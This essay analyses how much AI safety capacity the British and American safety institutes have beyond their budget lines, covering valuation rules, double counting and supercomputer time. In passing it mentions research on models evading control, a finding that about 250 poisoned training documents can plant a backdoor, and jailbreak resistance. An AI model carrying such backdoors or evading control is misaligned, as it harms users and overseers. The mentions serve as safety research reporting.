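# Government AI safety capacity that safety institute budgets leave out

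## What a safety institute's budget line shows

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies the risks they pose and advises officials about them. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023, the United States followed soon after, and several other countries now have one. People usually judge a government's spending on AI safety by its institute's annual budget, partly because that number is the easiest to find. In November 2026, for example, the Associated Press reported that the American institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

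Each number is a budget line, the sum a government assigns by name to one body or programme for one year. An institute can also use resources it doesn't pay for, such as hours on a national supercomputer or an analyst on loan from an intelligence agency. These are part of a government's safety capacity, which is the people, computing, model access and knowledge it can use to find, measure and reduce risks from advanced AI. Off-budget capacity is the part that an institute or government can use but that isn't in the institute's budget line. It helps to know what the two budget lines contain before asking how much off-budget capacity would change the comparison, and the lines are less settled than "one-eighth" suggests.

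### The two institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly tests leading AI systems before their public release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and researches ways to make the systems safer, both with its own staff and through more than £15 million in grants (AI Security Institute, *About*). Its researchers ask, for example, how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well built-in safeguards prevent misuse, and whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), then its parent department.

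AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. DSIT's *Performance report* links the name change to a focus on AI's risks to national security. Other governments have copied the model. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 answer to a parliamentary question, Lloyd (2026) described AISI as the first state-backed organisation of its kind and said it had formal agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts.

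AISI's place in government changed in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new administration disbanded DSIT. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the minister Ruth Anderson told peers AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, would go to a new business and science department. So AISI no longer shares a department with the country's largest research budget. The move seems to have happened, since the Cabinet Office announced a change in AISI's leadership in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as AISI's directors, on a website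 whose outdated footer still placed the institute in DSIT.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" across all its agencies, which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The centre's budget therefore appears under different names in different years, and most of the figures below date from its time as CAISI.

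CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The centre tests commercial AI systems for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and it assesses leading Chinese models. Its position is less secure than AISI's. According to the AP story on ABC News, it has had no permanent director for months, has stopped publishing its research, and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

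### One institute, several budgets

The most often quoted figure for AISI's budget, £66 million a year, is out of date. DSIT allotted that sum for the financial year 2025/26, which ran from April to March, as part of a £13.9 billion research and development budget. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, the revised budget it asked Parliament to approve late in that year, put AISI at £69.0 million. On 30 October 2025, DSIT (2025) set a lower allocation of £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. AISI's website still gave £66 million in June 2026, two months after the lower figure took effect.

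AISI's £60 million probably survived the end of the department that planned it. Anderson told the Lords that UKRI's £9.22 billion would continue, though Computer Weekly reports no such assurance about AISI's money. In October 2026 the Treasury promised the institute an "additional" £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), and the word "additional" only makes sense if the existing allocation stands. The announcement doesn't say what period the £120 million covers. If the Treasury spread it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, AISI would have £100 million a year. If it all fell in one year, AISI would have £180 million that year.

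The AP's ratio also suggests that £60 million is the current figure. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, converted the £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the American $10 million.

AISI's money is also included in larger sums. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* places the £240 million within £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading and profiting from AI. Counting the whole £2 billion as capability spending (public money meant to make AI more powerful, more available or more widely used) and the £240 million as safety spending would count the £240 million twice. The £120 million likewise came in a Budget with more than £700 million for what *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) calls "AI safety and British tech firms". That description is accurate but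 easy to misquote as £700 million for AI safety alone.

The American figures differ for other reasons. The statement that accompanied Congress's spending law for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The AP's figure is therefore the most that Congress set aside for the centre by name, and it leaves out at least $45 million of other AI work at the same agency.

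*NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives a slightly different figure for the centre's existing budget, $11.0 million, without explaining the extra million. It also reports a request to raise the budget to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, an increase of about 155%, in a year when the administration proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

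The $28 million is best treated as a request, since it is unclear whether the centre will get it. When Gates and Szakal presented their slides in June 2026, the House had produced a figure of $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, with no separate amount shown for the centre. The Senate had not yet produced its version, and the two versions still had to be reconciled. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and five weeks later the AP was still reporting the allocation as $10 million.

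The ratio of British to American figures depends heavily on which ones are compared. The table below divides three British figures by four American ones, at the October 2026 exchange rate. The £100 million column assumes the even three-year spread described above, which the Treasury has not confirmed.

| American figure | UK at £60m (current plan) | UK at £66m (2025/26 plan) | UK at £100m (hypothetical) |
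|---|---|---|---|
| $10m: ceiling for the centre, fiscal 2026 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| $11m: NIST's figure for the centre | 7.3 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| $28m: request for the centre, fiscal 2027 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| $55m: floor for all AI work at NIST, fiscal 2026 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Not every comparison in the table is sensible. The $55 million pays for general research on AI measurement as well as tests of the most advanced models, so comparing all of it with AISI's budget overstates US capacity for such testing. But some of that research presumably helps the centre's testers, and comparing only $10 million leaves it out entirely. The British advantage could plausibly be anything from less than twofold to more than tenfold, without counting any resources outside the budgets.

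### What a budget line can and cannot record

A budget line records money, for one year, under one body's name. Each of these limits hides something.

British departmental budgets include depreciation, the yearly loss in value of things a department owns. It made up £502.1 million of the £1,177.5 million that DSIT had for day-to-day spending in 2025-26. Depreciation is charged to the owner, so if AISI runs an experiment on someone else's supercomputer, the cost of the machine appears in the owner's accounts and not in AISI's budget. Staff on secondment can also be missing from the budget. A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for one body while remaining employed by another, and the bill that the employer sends to the host is called a recharge. DSIT expected £1.0 million of income from "secondments recharges" in 2025-26, out of total income of £1,530.8 million. If the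 employer sends no bill, the host's budget does not reflect the extra worker.

Comparing single-year budget figures can give a misleading trend. The same DSIT memorandum records no research spending by AISI in 2024-25, on the ground that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26". By then the institute was about 17 months old and had been working under its earlier name, so its costs presumably sat under another heading. British spending therefore appears to rise from zero to £69 million, though much of the rise was a change in bookkeeping. Payments can also slip from one year to the next, as a £95 million instalment on the Met Office's supercomputer did. That instalment accounts for all of the agency's apparent growth in research spending.

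A budget line also covers only one body. Parliamentary rules require DSIT to put each budget under one heading even where the spending serves several purposes, and departments move money among themselves during the year. In 2025-26 DSIT transferred a net £65.0 million of its capital budget to other departments. If a defence ministry pays for its own tests of an AI system, the cost appears in the defence budget, even if the results are useful to the safety institute. On a smaller scale, the head of NIST is also acting director of CAISI, and his salary presumably comes from NIST's general funds.

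Some resources have no price, or only a nominal one. The Treasury's October announcement included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits are a contribution in kind, meaning goods, services or staff time supplied without a payment to or from the institute. Whether they are really worth £200 million depends on how one values donated resources, which requires separate rules.

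AISI itself lists much more than its budget among its resources. The £66 million comes first, followed by priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, early access to leading models, and collaborations with outside research teams. The £1.5 billion is more than twenty times the annual budget, but it can't be compared directly with one institute's spending for a year because it is the value of machines that serve many users over several years.

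Off-budget capacity comes in five main kinds:

- Public supercomputing centres give an institute time on their machines, which they allocate in GPU-hours (one AI chip used for one hour).
- Other agencies lend it staff whom they continue to employ, an arrangement known in the United States as a detail.
- AI companies grant it pre-deployment access, which is permission to use a model before its public release.
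- Universities, host institutions and other partners carry out research or provide services for which the institute does not pay the full cost.
- Defence and intelligence agencies pay for assurance, meaning testing, evaluation and other work that gives grounds for trusting, or distrusting, an AI system in a given use.

### The claim of underinvestment

People who say governments spend too little on AI safety mostly argue from budget lines. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and 25 other signatories, including universities, think tanks and software companies, wrote to the members of Congress who oversee NIST's funding. Their letter, ARI (2026), cites the $55 million and the $10 million and calls on Congress to "not only maintain these funding levels but increase them". The signatories want to protect the public from harm, but they put at least as much weight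 on American competitiveness and public trust in AI. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. The AP added to this case by noting that Britain, which has the much larger institute, is "far less celebrated for its frontier technologies".

British critics more often compare public spending with private spending. During the Lords' questions about the end of DSIT, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon said that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year and that "our spending as a country will be roughly 0.3% of that", or some £1.5 billion. He was talking about AI in general, not safety; AISI's £60 million would be about 0.012% of the companies' total. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that the factory inspectorate of 1833 began with four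 inspectors for thousands of mills, and called the inspectorate "insufficient to the scale of the challenge". He went on to praise AISI's hundred-odd technical experts, but critics see today's budgets in much the same way as he saw the inspectorate.

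## Rules for counting resources that are not cash

Correcting an argument based on budget lines requires putting a value on things that nobody sold, such as the AI Biosecurity Lab's credits of up to £200 million. That figure presumably reflects what OpenAI and Anthropic charge their customers. Running the models might cost the companies much less, and the lab might not use all the credits. Adding £200 million to Britain's safety spending would therefore mean choosing to value the credits at customer prices and to count all of them, used or not. The same choices would have to apply to capability spending.

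### Three values for the same gift

A contribution in kind has at least three defensible values. The cost to the giver is what the giver spends to supply the resource. Replacement cost is what the user would have to pay for the same resource on the market. Opportunity cost is what the resource would have been worth in the most valuable use someone would otherwise have made of it.

Suppose a public computing centre gives a safety institute 100,000 free GPU-hours (all prices here are invented). Electricity, maintenance and support cost the centre £0.40 per GPU-hour. Including the purchase price of the machine, spread over its working life, brings the full cost to £1.20. A commercial cloud company would charge £2.50. If the machine is busy, the centre has to turn away a project worth £4 per GPU-hour to its users. If the machine would otherwise be idle, nobody else loses the use of it.

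| Method | Value of 100,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Cost to the giver, running costs only | £40,000 |
| Cost to the giver, with a share of the purchase price | £120,000 |
| Replacement cost | £250,000 |
| Best use forgone, busy machine | £400,000 |
| Best use forgone, idle machine | £0 |

Which value to use depends on the question. Cost to the giver suits questions about how much a government spends, because budgets also record costs. Replacement cost is better for questions about what an institute can do, since an institute with free computing can run the same experiments as one that pays £250,000 for it. But replacement cost can exaggerate what the gift is worth to the institute. If the institute would have bought only 30,000 hours at the market price, the gift saves it £75,000, and it values the other 70,000 hours at less than £2.50 each. The best use forgone measures what everyone else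 gave up, but it is the hardest value to estimate because it depends on projects that never happened.

Comparisons of public spending on safety and capability should probably default to valuing non-cash resources at what they cost the provider, with replacement cost listed separately where a market price exists. The two should not be added together, because a total that values staff at their salaries and computing at cloud prices is neither what the government spent nor what the institute would have had to pay.

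### How official systems set a value

Statisticians who measure research spending have the same problem with free resources. Their standard international guide is the *Frascati Manual 2015*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2015). It values research inputs at the price the purchaser paid, so it leaves out of the totals any laboratory equipment or materials that one institution gives another, though a country may report their market value separately. Statisticians may, however, include an estimate of the market value or cost of use of buildings that a university or public institute uses rent-free, provided they don't count the same cost again for the supplier.

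A separate chapter, the OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), covers facilities that a government runs for other people's research. In principle, the subsidy is the economic cost of the service, which can include opportunity cost, minus any fees. For actual statistics, the OECD recommends a simpler method, in which compilers count the purchase of the machine when it appears in the budget, then count each year's running costs minus fees. They leave out depreciation because it would count the purchase price a second time. In the example above, £40,000 would count in the year of the gift. The chapter also recommends leaving out indirect support that has no proven valuation method. This is a useful precedent for resources with no market, such as early access to a model, which are easier to describe than to price.

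American grant rules are more generous. Some federal grants require recipients to contribute resources of their own, an arrangement called cost sharing, and the contributions need not be cash. eCFR's *Cost sharing*, a section of the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets the values:

- An employee whom another organisation lends counts at regular pay plus reasonable benefits and overheads, provided that the work uses the skills for which the employer normally pays that person. A cryptographer on loan to answer telephones would not qualify at a cryptographer's rate.
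- A volunteer counts at the rate the recipient pays for similar work, or at the local market rate if the recipient employs nobody with the right skills.
- Equipment on loan counts for no more than its fair rental value, and donated space for no more than the rent of comparable private premises nearby.
- Donated buildings and land usually count at their remaining value in the donor's accounts or their market value, whichever is lower.

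The American rules thus value staff at what they cost the giver and cap the value of equipment at something close to replacement cost. If the cloud price is a fair rental value, the 100,000 GPU-hours could count for up to £250,000, over six times the figure under the OECD's budget method. Both figures are reasonable, because the OECD method measures what a government budgets for, while the grant rules measure what a recipient brings to a project. The grant rules presumably set ceilings because recipients gain from high valuations. Institutes that want to look well equipped and governments that want to look serious about safety have a similar incentive.

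The US government's own tally of AI research spending counts only money, so it requires no valuation of other resources. The tally comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), uses final budget authority for fiscal 2024, enacted appropriations for 2025 and the President's request for 2026. These are amounts that agencies had permission to spend or asked for. The salary of an analyst on loan to another agency would appear only in the lender's figures, and only if the lender classed it as research.

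### Deciding what belongs in the count

The quantity must be right as well as the price. Announcements often describe what an institute may use, which can be far more than it does use, as with the "up to" in the biosecurity credits. Use is the better measure of effort, and the OECD likewise counts only research that took place in the period. Capacity on standby still has some value, because an institute might suddenly need a great deal of computing when a dangerous model appears. A sensible compromise would be to follow the manual's rule for research facilities that run only a few times a year, which lets the owner count what it spends to keep the facility ready, minus whatever users' fees cover. A computing reserve could then count at the cost of holding it, not at the price of the unused hours.

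Large figures also often describe shared resources, such as the £1.5 billion of public computing to which AISI has priority access. If a £500 million machine lasts five years and an institute uses 2% of it, the institute's share of the purchase price is £2 million a year, or 0.4% of the headline figure. When a resource has several uses, the OECD suggests dividing it among them according to the number of staff who use it, floor space or time. For budget items that only partly fund research, it suggests applying fixed percentages. Compilers should publish these percentages so that others can check them.

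Who directs the work also matters. An institute can tell an analyst on secondment what to investigate. It may learn just as much from a defence ministry's tests, but it can't choose which models the ministry tests or for which dangers. The OECD draws a similar line for outside staff. If they are fully part of a unit's research and work under its management, their cost counts towards the unit's own research, whereas a separate project commissioned from a consultant counts as research bought from someone else. Both the analyst and the ministry's tests add to the government's safety capacity. A comparison of institutes should count only the analyst, because otherwise every institute could claim all the useful research it reads.

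Relabelling is harder to detect, and climate spending shows how large a problem it can be. The White House budget office reported $13.2 billion of federal climate funding in 2017. *Climate Change* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined six agencies. It found that 94% of the climate money they reported went to programmes that touch on climate change but are not dedicated to it, such as nuclear energy research. Such programmes can still be relevant to the climate, as nuclear power is to emissions, but counting them means that the total could rise or fall without any change in what the government was doing about the climate. GAO also found in 2006 that the budget office had included some agencies in some years and not in others, without explanation. In 2011 officials told GAO that agencies interpreted the definitions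 of climate funding differently, partly because programmes that concern climate change are hard to separate from those that don't.

AI safety has the same difficulty, because governments paid for cyber defence, biosecurity and software testing long before safety institutes existed. A count for a single year can include this older work if it reduces risks from advanced AI, but a claim that safety effort has grown should be based only on work that would not otherwise have happened.

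The American tally of AI research spending may already include some relabelled work. NITRD's online dashboard lists about $3.0 billion of AI research for fiscal 2024, including supplemental money, while the tables in the May 2026 supplement add up to $3.9 billion for the same year. The dashboard uses the enacted budget and the supplement uses the final one, so part of the difference may be a real increase in funding. But 30% is a large difference, and agencies may also have changed which research they count as AI. An older page, NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, warned readers to compare its AI figures only with others that NITRD had reported, but even those comparisons now look risky.

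### Counting each resource once

Double counting can happen whenever two bodies can truthfully report the same resource. If a ministry gives a university £10 million for safety research, the ministry can report funding the research and the university can report performing it. Adding the two reports gives a total of £20 million for £10 million of research.

The OECD avoids double counting by counting from one side at a time. It prefers reports from whoever performs the research, because the performer knows whether the money was spent on research and in which year. An intermediary that only passes money on excludes that money from its own totals. When outside staff work as part of a host's research team, the host, not their employer, reports their cost.

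The alternative is to count by funder. Budgets are available sooner than surveys of performers, and they show more clearly what the government was trying to achieve. To avoid double counting, compilers subtract money that comes from elsewhere. The OECD gives the example of a government institute with a budget of 10 million, including 3 million for contract research that outsiders pay for. Only 7 million counts, since the rest is already in the outsiders' budgets.

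Funder-based counts also classify each project by its main purpose, so fuel cells for remote military bases count as defence research even though the engineering concerns energy. Searching budgets for AI safety spending would therefore miss a defence ministry's AI safety tests, but a survey of the laboratories that ran them might find them.

Totals by performer and by funder rarely match, and the OECD advises countries to publish the difference and explain it where they can. A careful count can't mix the two methods. AISI's budget line already includes its grants to outside researchers, so adding the research that universities do with those grants would count the money twice.

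The cost-sharing rules in the eCFR also prohibit a recipient from using one contribution to satisfy two federal awards. The recipient can't count something the federal government has already paid for through another award, unless a statute allows it. The contribution must be verifiable in the recipient's records, which makes it possible to enforce both rules.

The ban on counting what the government has already bought helps prevent double counting in comparisons of AI safety and capability spending. A government that buys a supercomputer to strengthen its AI industry has probably counted the whole price as capability spending. If a safety institute then uses 2% of the machine, 2% of the price should move from capability to safety, rather than be counted in both.

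NITRD avoids double counting by sorting research into 12 categories and reporting each programme once, under its main focus. For instance, general methods for machine vision go under AI, while robotics has its own category. Research on security flaws specific to AI systems goes under AI, and other cybersecurity research goes under cybersecurity. When NITRD created the AI category for fiscal 2020, it also rewrote the category for human interaction with computers so the two would not overlap.

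Much AI research falls outside the AI category, so agencies estimate how much of their research in other categories is relevant to AI. For fiscal 2026, the National Science and Technology Council lists $1,834.0 million in the AI category and $988.8 million of relevant work in other categories, just over $2.8 billion in all. The totals for the other 11 categories already include that relevant work, so adding the $2.8 billion to them would count the $988.8 million twice.

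The estimates vary widely between agencies. In the category for large-scale data, the health research agency ARPA-H classes all of its $42.3 million as relevant to AI. The National Institutes of Health class about 40% of theirs that way, the National Science Foundation 30% and NIST 12%. These may be real differences in the research, but the tables don't show how the agencies reached their figures. The tables also have no category for AI safety. The AI category includes work on security and evaluation as well as work to make AI more capable, so the $2.8 billion measures neither safety spending nor capability spending.

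### The same-rule test

Governments also support AI capability in ways that their most visible budget lines omit, such as cheap computing, university funding and tax relief for companies' research. Even the OECD's carefully compiled budget totals exclude research tax relief, and they exclude investments in the shares of research ventures because the government receives an asset in return. Counting hidden resources only for safety will therefore make the imbalance between capability and safety support look smaller than it is. The same-rule test prevents this by requiring that any kind of resource counted for safety also be counted for capability.

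Let C be capability spending and S be safety spending, both from budget lines. Let c and s be the off-budget additions to each. The recount lowers the ratio of capability to safety spending if

(C + c) / (S + s) < C / S.

Multiplying both sides by S(S + s), which is positive, gives

S(C + c) < C(S + s).

Both sides contain CS. Subtracting it leaves Sc < Cs, and dividing by CS gives

c / C < s / S.

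So the ratio falls only if the additions increase safety spending by a larger percentage than they increase capability spending.

Suppose capability resources (C) total 1,000 and safety resources (S) total 10, a ratio of 100. Adding 20 to safety alone lowers the ratio to about 33, and two-thirds of the imbalance seems to disappear. If the same search adds 2,000 to capability, the totals become 3,000 and 30, and the ratio returns to 100. The absolute gap triples, from 990 to 2,970, so a critic who cares about the gap would think the recount made things look worse.

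The test doesn't always favour the critics. Capability spending is 100 times safety spending in this example, so each 1 added to safety needs 100 added to capability to keep the ratio unchanged. Suppose neither budget line includes a computing pool worth 100. If safety work uses 2% of the pool and capability work uses the rest, the ratio falls from 100 to 91.5. If safety work uses only 0.5%, the ratio rises to about 105. The ratio falls when safety's share of the pool is larger than its share of the original spending, S / (C + S), which is about 1% here. If C already includes the pool's price, moving any amount from capability to safety lowers the ratio, and moving 2 lowers it to about 83.

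The test also makes disagreements about valuation less serious. Suppose the additions are 20 for safety and 1,000 for capability, which gives a ratio of about 67. A stricter method that halved both additions would give 75. A method that scales both additions equally changes the size of the correction but not its direction. The scaling might be unequal if most of the safety addition were staff and most of the capability addition were computing, because cloud prices would then inflate mainly the capability side.

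### A checklist for each item

- How much of the resource is there in its own units, such as GPU-hours, staff-months or days of access, and over what period?
- Did anyone use it, or was it only available?
- If others share it, what portion went to safety work, and who measured that portion?
- Does the institute decide what the resource is for, or does it only benefit from the results?
- Would the work have gone ahead anyway under another name?
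- Is its value the cost to the giver, the replacement cost or the best use forgone, and do the other items in the same total use that method?
- Is the money already in another budget line, including one on the capability side?
- What is the equivalent resource on the capability side, and has the count included it at a value reached in the same way?
- Which public record would let an outsider check the answers?

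## Time on national supercomputers

A supercomputer has thousands of chips that can work together on one problem. Users of public machines usually pay nothing. They apply for a number of GPU-hours, and a project with 100,000 GPU-hours can run 100 chips for 1,000 hours or 1,000 chips for 100 hours. Supercomputing centres meter the use of their machines, so computing time should be the easiest kind of off-budget capacity to measure.

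### How Britain shares out the hours

Britain's public AI computing programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its main machine is Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol opened in July 2025. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 NVIDIA chips and that Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel chips. UKRI now also offers time on Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine (*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*).

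Most users apply for time through competitive calls. One that closed in July 2026, the *AI open access call* (2026), offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI but no funding. Applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. Each had to review up to five other proposals, in pools arranged so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers and allocate hours from the top tier down, partly by lottery, until the hours run out.

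The call's priorities were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. AI safety wasn't on the list, so a safety project would have had to fit under another heading or get access some other way. First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months through a simpler route, which is enough to test a method but not to train a large model.

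### Which safety work needs a supercomputer

Safety researchers mainly need a supercomputer when they want to change a model or look inside it. Both require the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run, retrain or inspect the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so *ISA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models write low-level computer code, covers only open-weight models. Outsiders see only a closed model's final answers and edited traces of reasoning, which limits their research to observing its behaviour.

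Some experiments require training a model from scratch because researchers need to control its training data from the start. Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group, used Isambard-AI for one such experiment, which tested whether a model behaves worse if its training data contains many stories about dangerous AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), its researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. Adding more text about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices, meaning choices that conflict with what people want from the system, from 45% to 9%. The researchers warn that they used simplified scenarios and models well below the frontier.

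AISI has used the machine for similar work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They studied how many malicious documents an attacker must add to training data to install a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the attacker can exploit later. According to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026), about 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Most people had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more.

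Training a model for such an experiment takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on an assumed 500 billion tokens therefore needs about 2 × 10²² operations. That would take about 14,000 hours on one chip sustaining an assumed 400 trillion operations per second. By this rough estimate, one training run exceeds a first-time user's whole award but takes only 0.03% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. A study that compares many models would need many runs.

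Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, can need similar amounts of computing time. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition to study AI systems that are good at mathematics, lets each team request up to 10,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H200 chips.

Other safety work uses much less computing time. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes retraining open-weight models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each training run took at most 1.59 hours on a single chip. In total, safety evaluation took 1,029 hours, compared with 45 hours for training.

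Supercomputer time does little for AISI's best-known work, its tests of leading models before release. Most of those models are closed and run mainly on machines that the developer owns or rents. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a different arrangement that AISI once tried with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. OpenMined placed AISI's secret biology questions and Anthropic's secret model weights in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that can prove which code it ran. The test then took less than two hours, so the obstacles were clearly getting Anthropic's agreement and protecting both sides' secrets, rather than a shortage of chips.

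Computing still affects the results of tests on closed models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that AI agents' measured capabilities change when testers raise the limit on how much computing the agents may use. But free time on the Bristol supercomputer doesn't help if the agent runs on a company's servers, and who pays for those servers is part of the question of model access. AISI also has its own cloud research platform, whose costs are presumably already in its budget. Supercomputer time therefore lets AISI do more research on models whose weights it has, but it can't replace access to the others.

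### Where the £1.5 billion came from

The AI Security Institute says on its website that its £1.5 billion of computing is in the AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations per second. The government cancelled the exascale project in 2024, and the £1.5 billion figure seems to date from 2023.

In 2023 the Conservative government announced a £900 million fund for supercomputers, apparently £800 million for an exascale machine in Edinburgh and £100 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). On the first day of that November's AI Safety Summit, it tripled the AIRR's share to £300 million, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. Three weeks later the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised the AIRR another £500 million over two years. The Treasury said this brought "total planned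 investment in compute" to more than £1.5 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement*. The £800 million for Edinburgh and the AIRR's £300 million and £500 million add up to £1.6 billion.

The Labour government elected in 2024 shelved most of this funding that August. DSIT said the previous government had promised the money but never put it in the department's budget (BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*). The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, later told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place" (Times Higher Education's *Kyle*, 2024). The AIRR's first £300 million was already in place and went ahead (City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*).

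Labour announced its own plan in July 2025, in DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025).

| Part of the programme | Promised in 2023 | After August 2024 | Plan of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR, first phase | £300m | Kept | Already under way |
| AIRR, expansion | £500m | Shelved | Over £1bn by 2030 |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £800m | Shelved | Up to £750m |

Most of the new money is for machines that don't exist yet, although AISI could cite it to argue that £1.5 billion is about right again, or even too low. In the roadmap, the Edinburgh system is expected in 2027 and a twentyfold increase in the AIRR's capacity by 2030, with annual spending still rising in 2029. In April 2026 Isambard-AI and Dawn had as many chips as at launch. *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online policy database, puts the government's commitment to those two machines at over £350 million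 by 2030, less than a quarter of AISI's figure.

The £1.5 billion is about 23 times AISI's old £66 million budget. But even if every machine were running, an assumed 10% share spread over five years would be only £30 million a year. On the same assumptions, £350 million would come to £7 million a year.

### AISI's own track

The 10% is an assumption because the government hasn't published the real share. The roadmap divides the AIRR's capacity into three tracks: general use, scientific research on national priorities, and dedicated access for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. It says AISI will use its hours to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and analyse the most serious risks. AISI decides how to divide these hours among its projects, so they clearly count as the institute's own resource and not just outside help. DSIT hasn't given the number of GPU-hours for the track either,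 and there seems to be no public figure for how many AISI has used.

Officials should be able to find out how much computing time each project uses. *Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025) described an online portal that sends this information back to the people who allocate time. Alam is the chief technology officer of the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI.

Outsiders can judge AISI's use of the machine only from examples. By its first anniversary, the machine had supported around 1,000 projects, and two of the ten that the University of Bristol described involved AISI. The university presumably chose the ten for interest, so that proportion is a poor guide to AISI's share of the hours. The university gives no hours for either AISI project, but it lists 50,000 for a study of financial forecasting, 180,000 for one of human movement, and more than 500,000 for language models in Welsh,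 Irish and other British languages. If each AISI project used 500,000 hours in a year, the two would together account for about 2% of the machine's capacity. That could be far too high for two experiments, but AISI may also have projects that nobody has written about.

AISI also shares some of its access with outside researchers. Geodesic Research thanks the institute for time on Isambard-AI in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a later paper about how training affects models' behaviour. This time works like a grant in kind, so a count should include it only once, either as AISI's computing or as support for outside researchers.

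The reorganisation of July 2026 separated AISI from the department that funds the computers. The guarantee may well have survived, but it looks weaker because AISI now relies on another department to honour it. UKRI and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now decide who gets time in the open calls.

### What a share of Isambard-AI is worth

Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year (5,448 × 24 × 365). The actual total must be lower because chips sit idle during repairs and between jobs. A 10% share would give AISI up to 4.8 million GPU-hours. At an assumed market price of £2 each, that many would be worth about £9.5 million, or 14% of the old £66 million budget and 16% of the current £60 million.

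The price can instead be based on the machine's actual cost. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the hardware, including the data centre and cooling, at over £200 million, and the total with electricity and staff at over £300 million for an expected life of five to six years. Dividing £300 million by the maximum number of GPU-hours gives £1.26 per GPU-hour over five years or £1.05 over six. Running costs alone, about £100 million, come to 42p per GPU-hour over five years. These are all slight underestimates, since the totals are "over" the round numbers.

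The table uses the five-year costs. The shares are all hypothetical, and so is the £2.

| AISI's assumed share | GPU-hours a year | Running cost (42p) | Full cost (£1.26) | Assumed market price (£2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5m | £0.2m | £0.6m | £1.0m |
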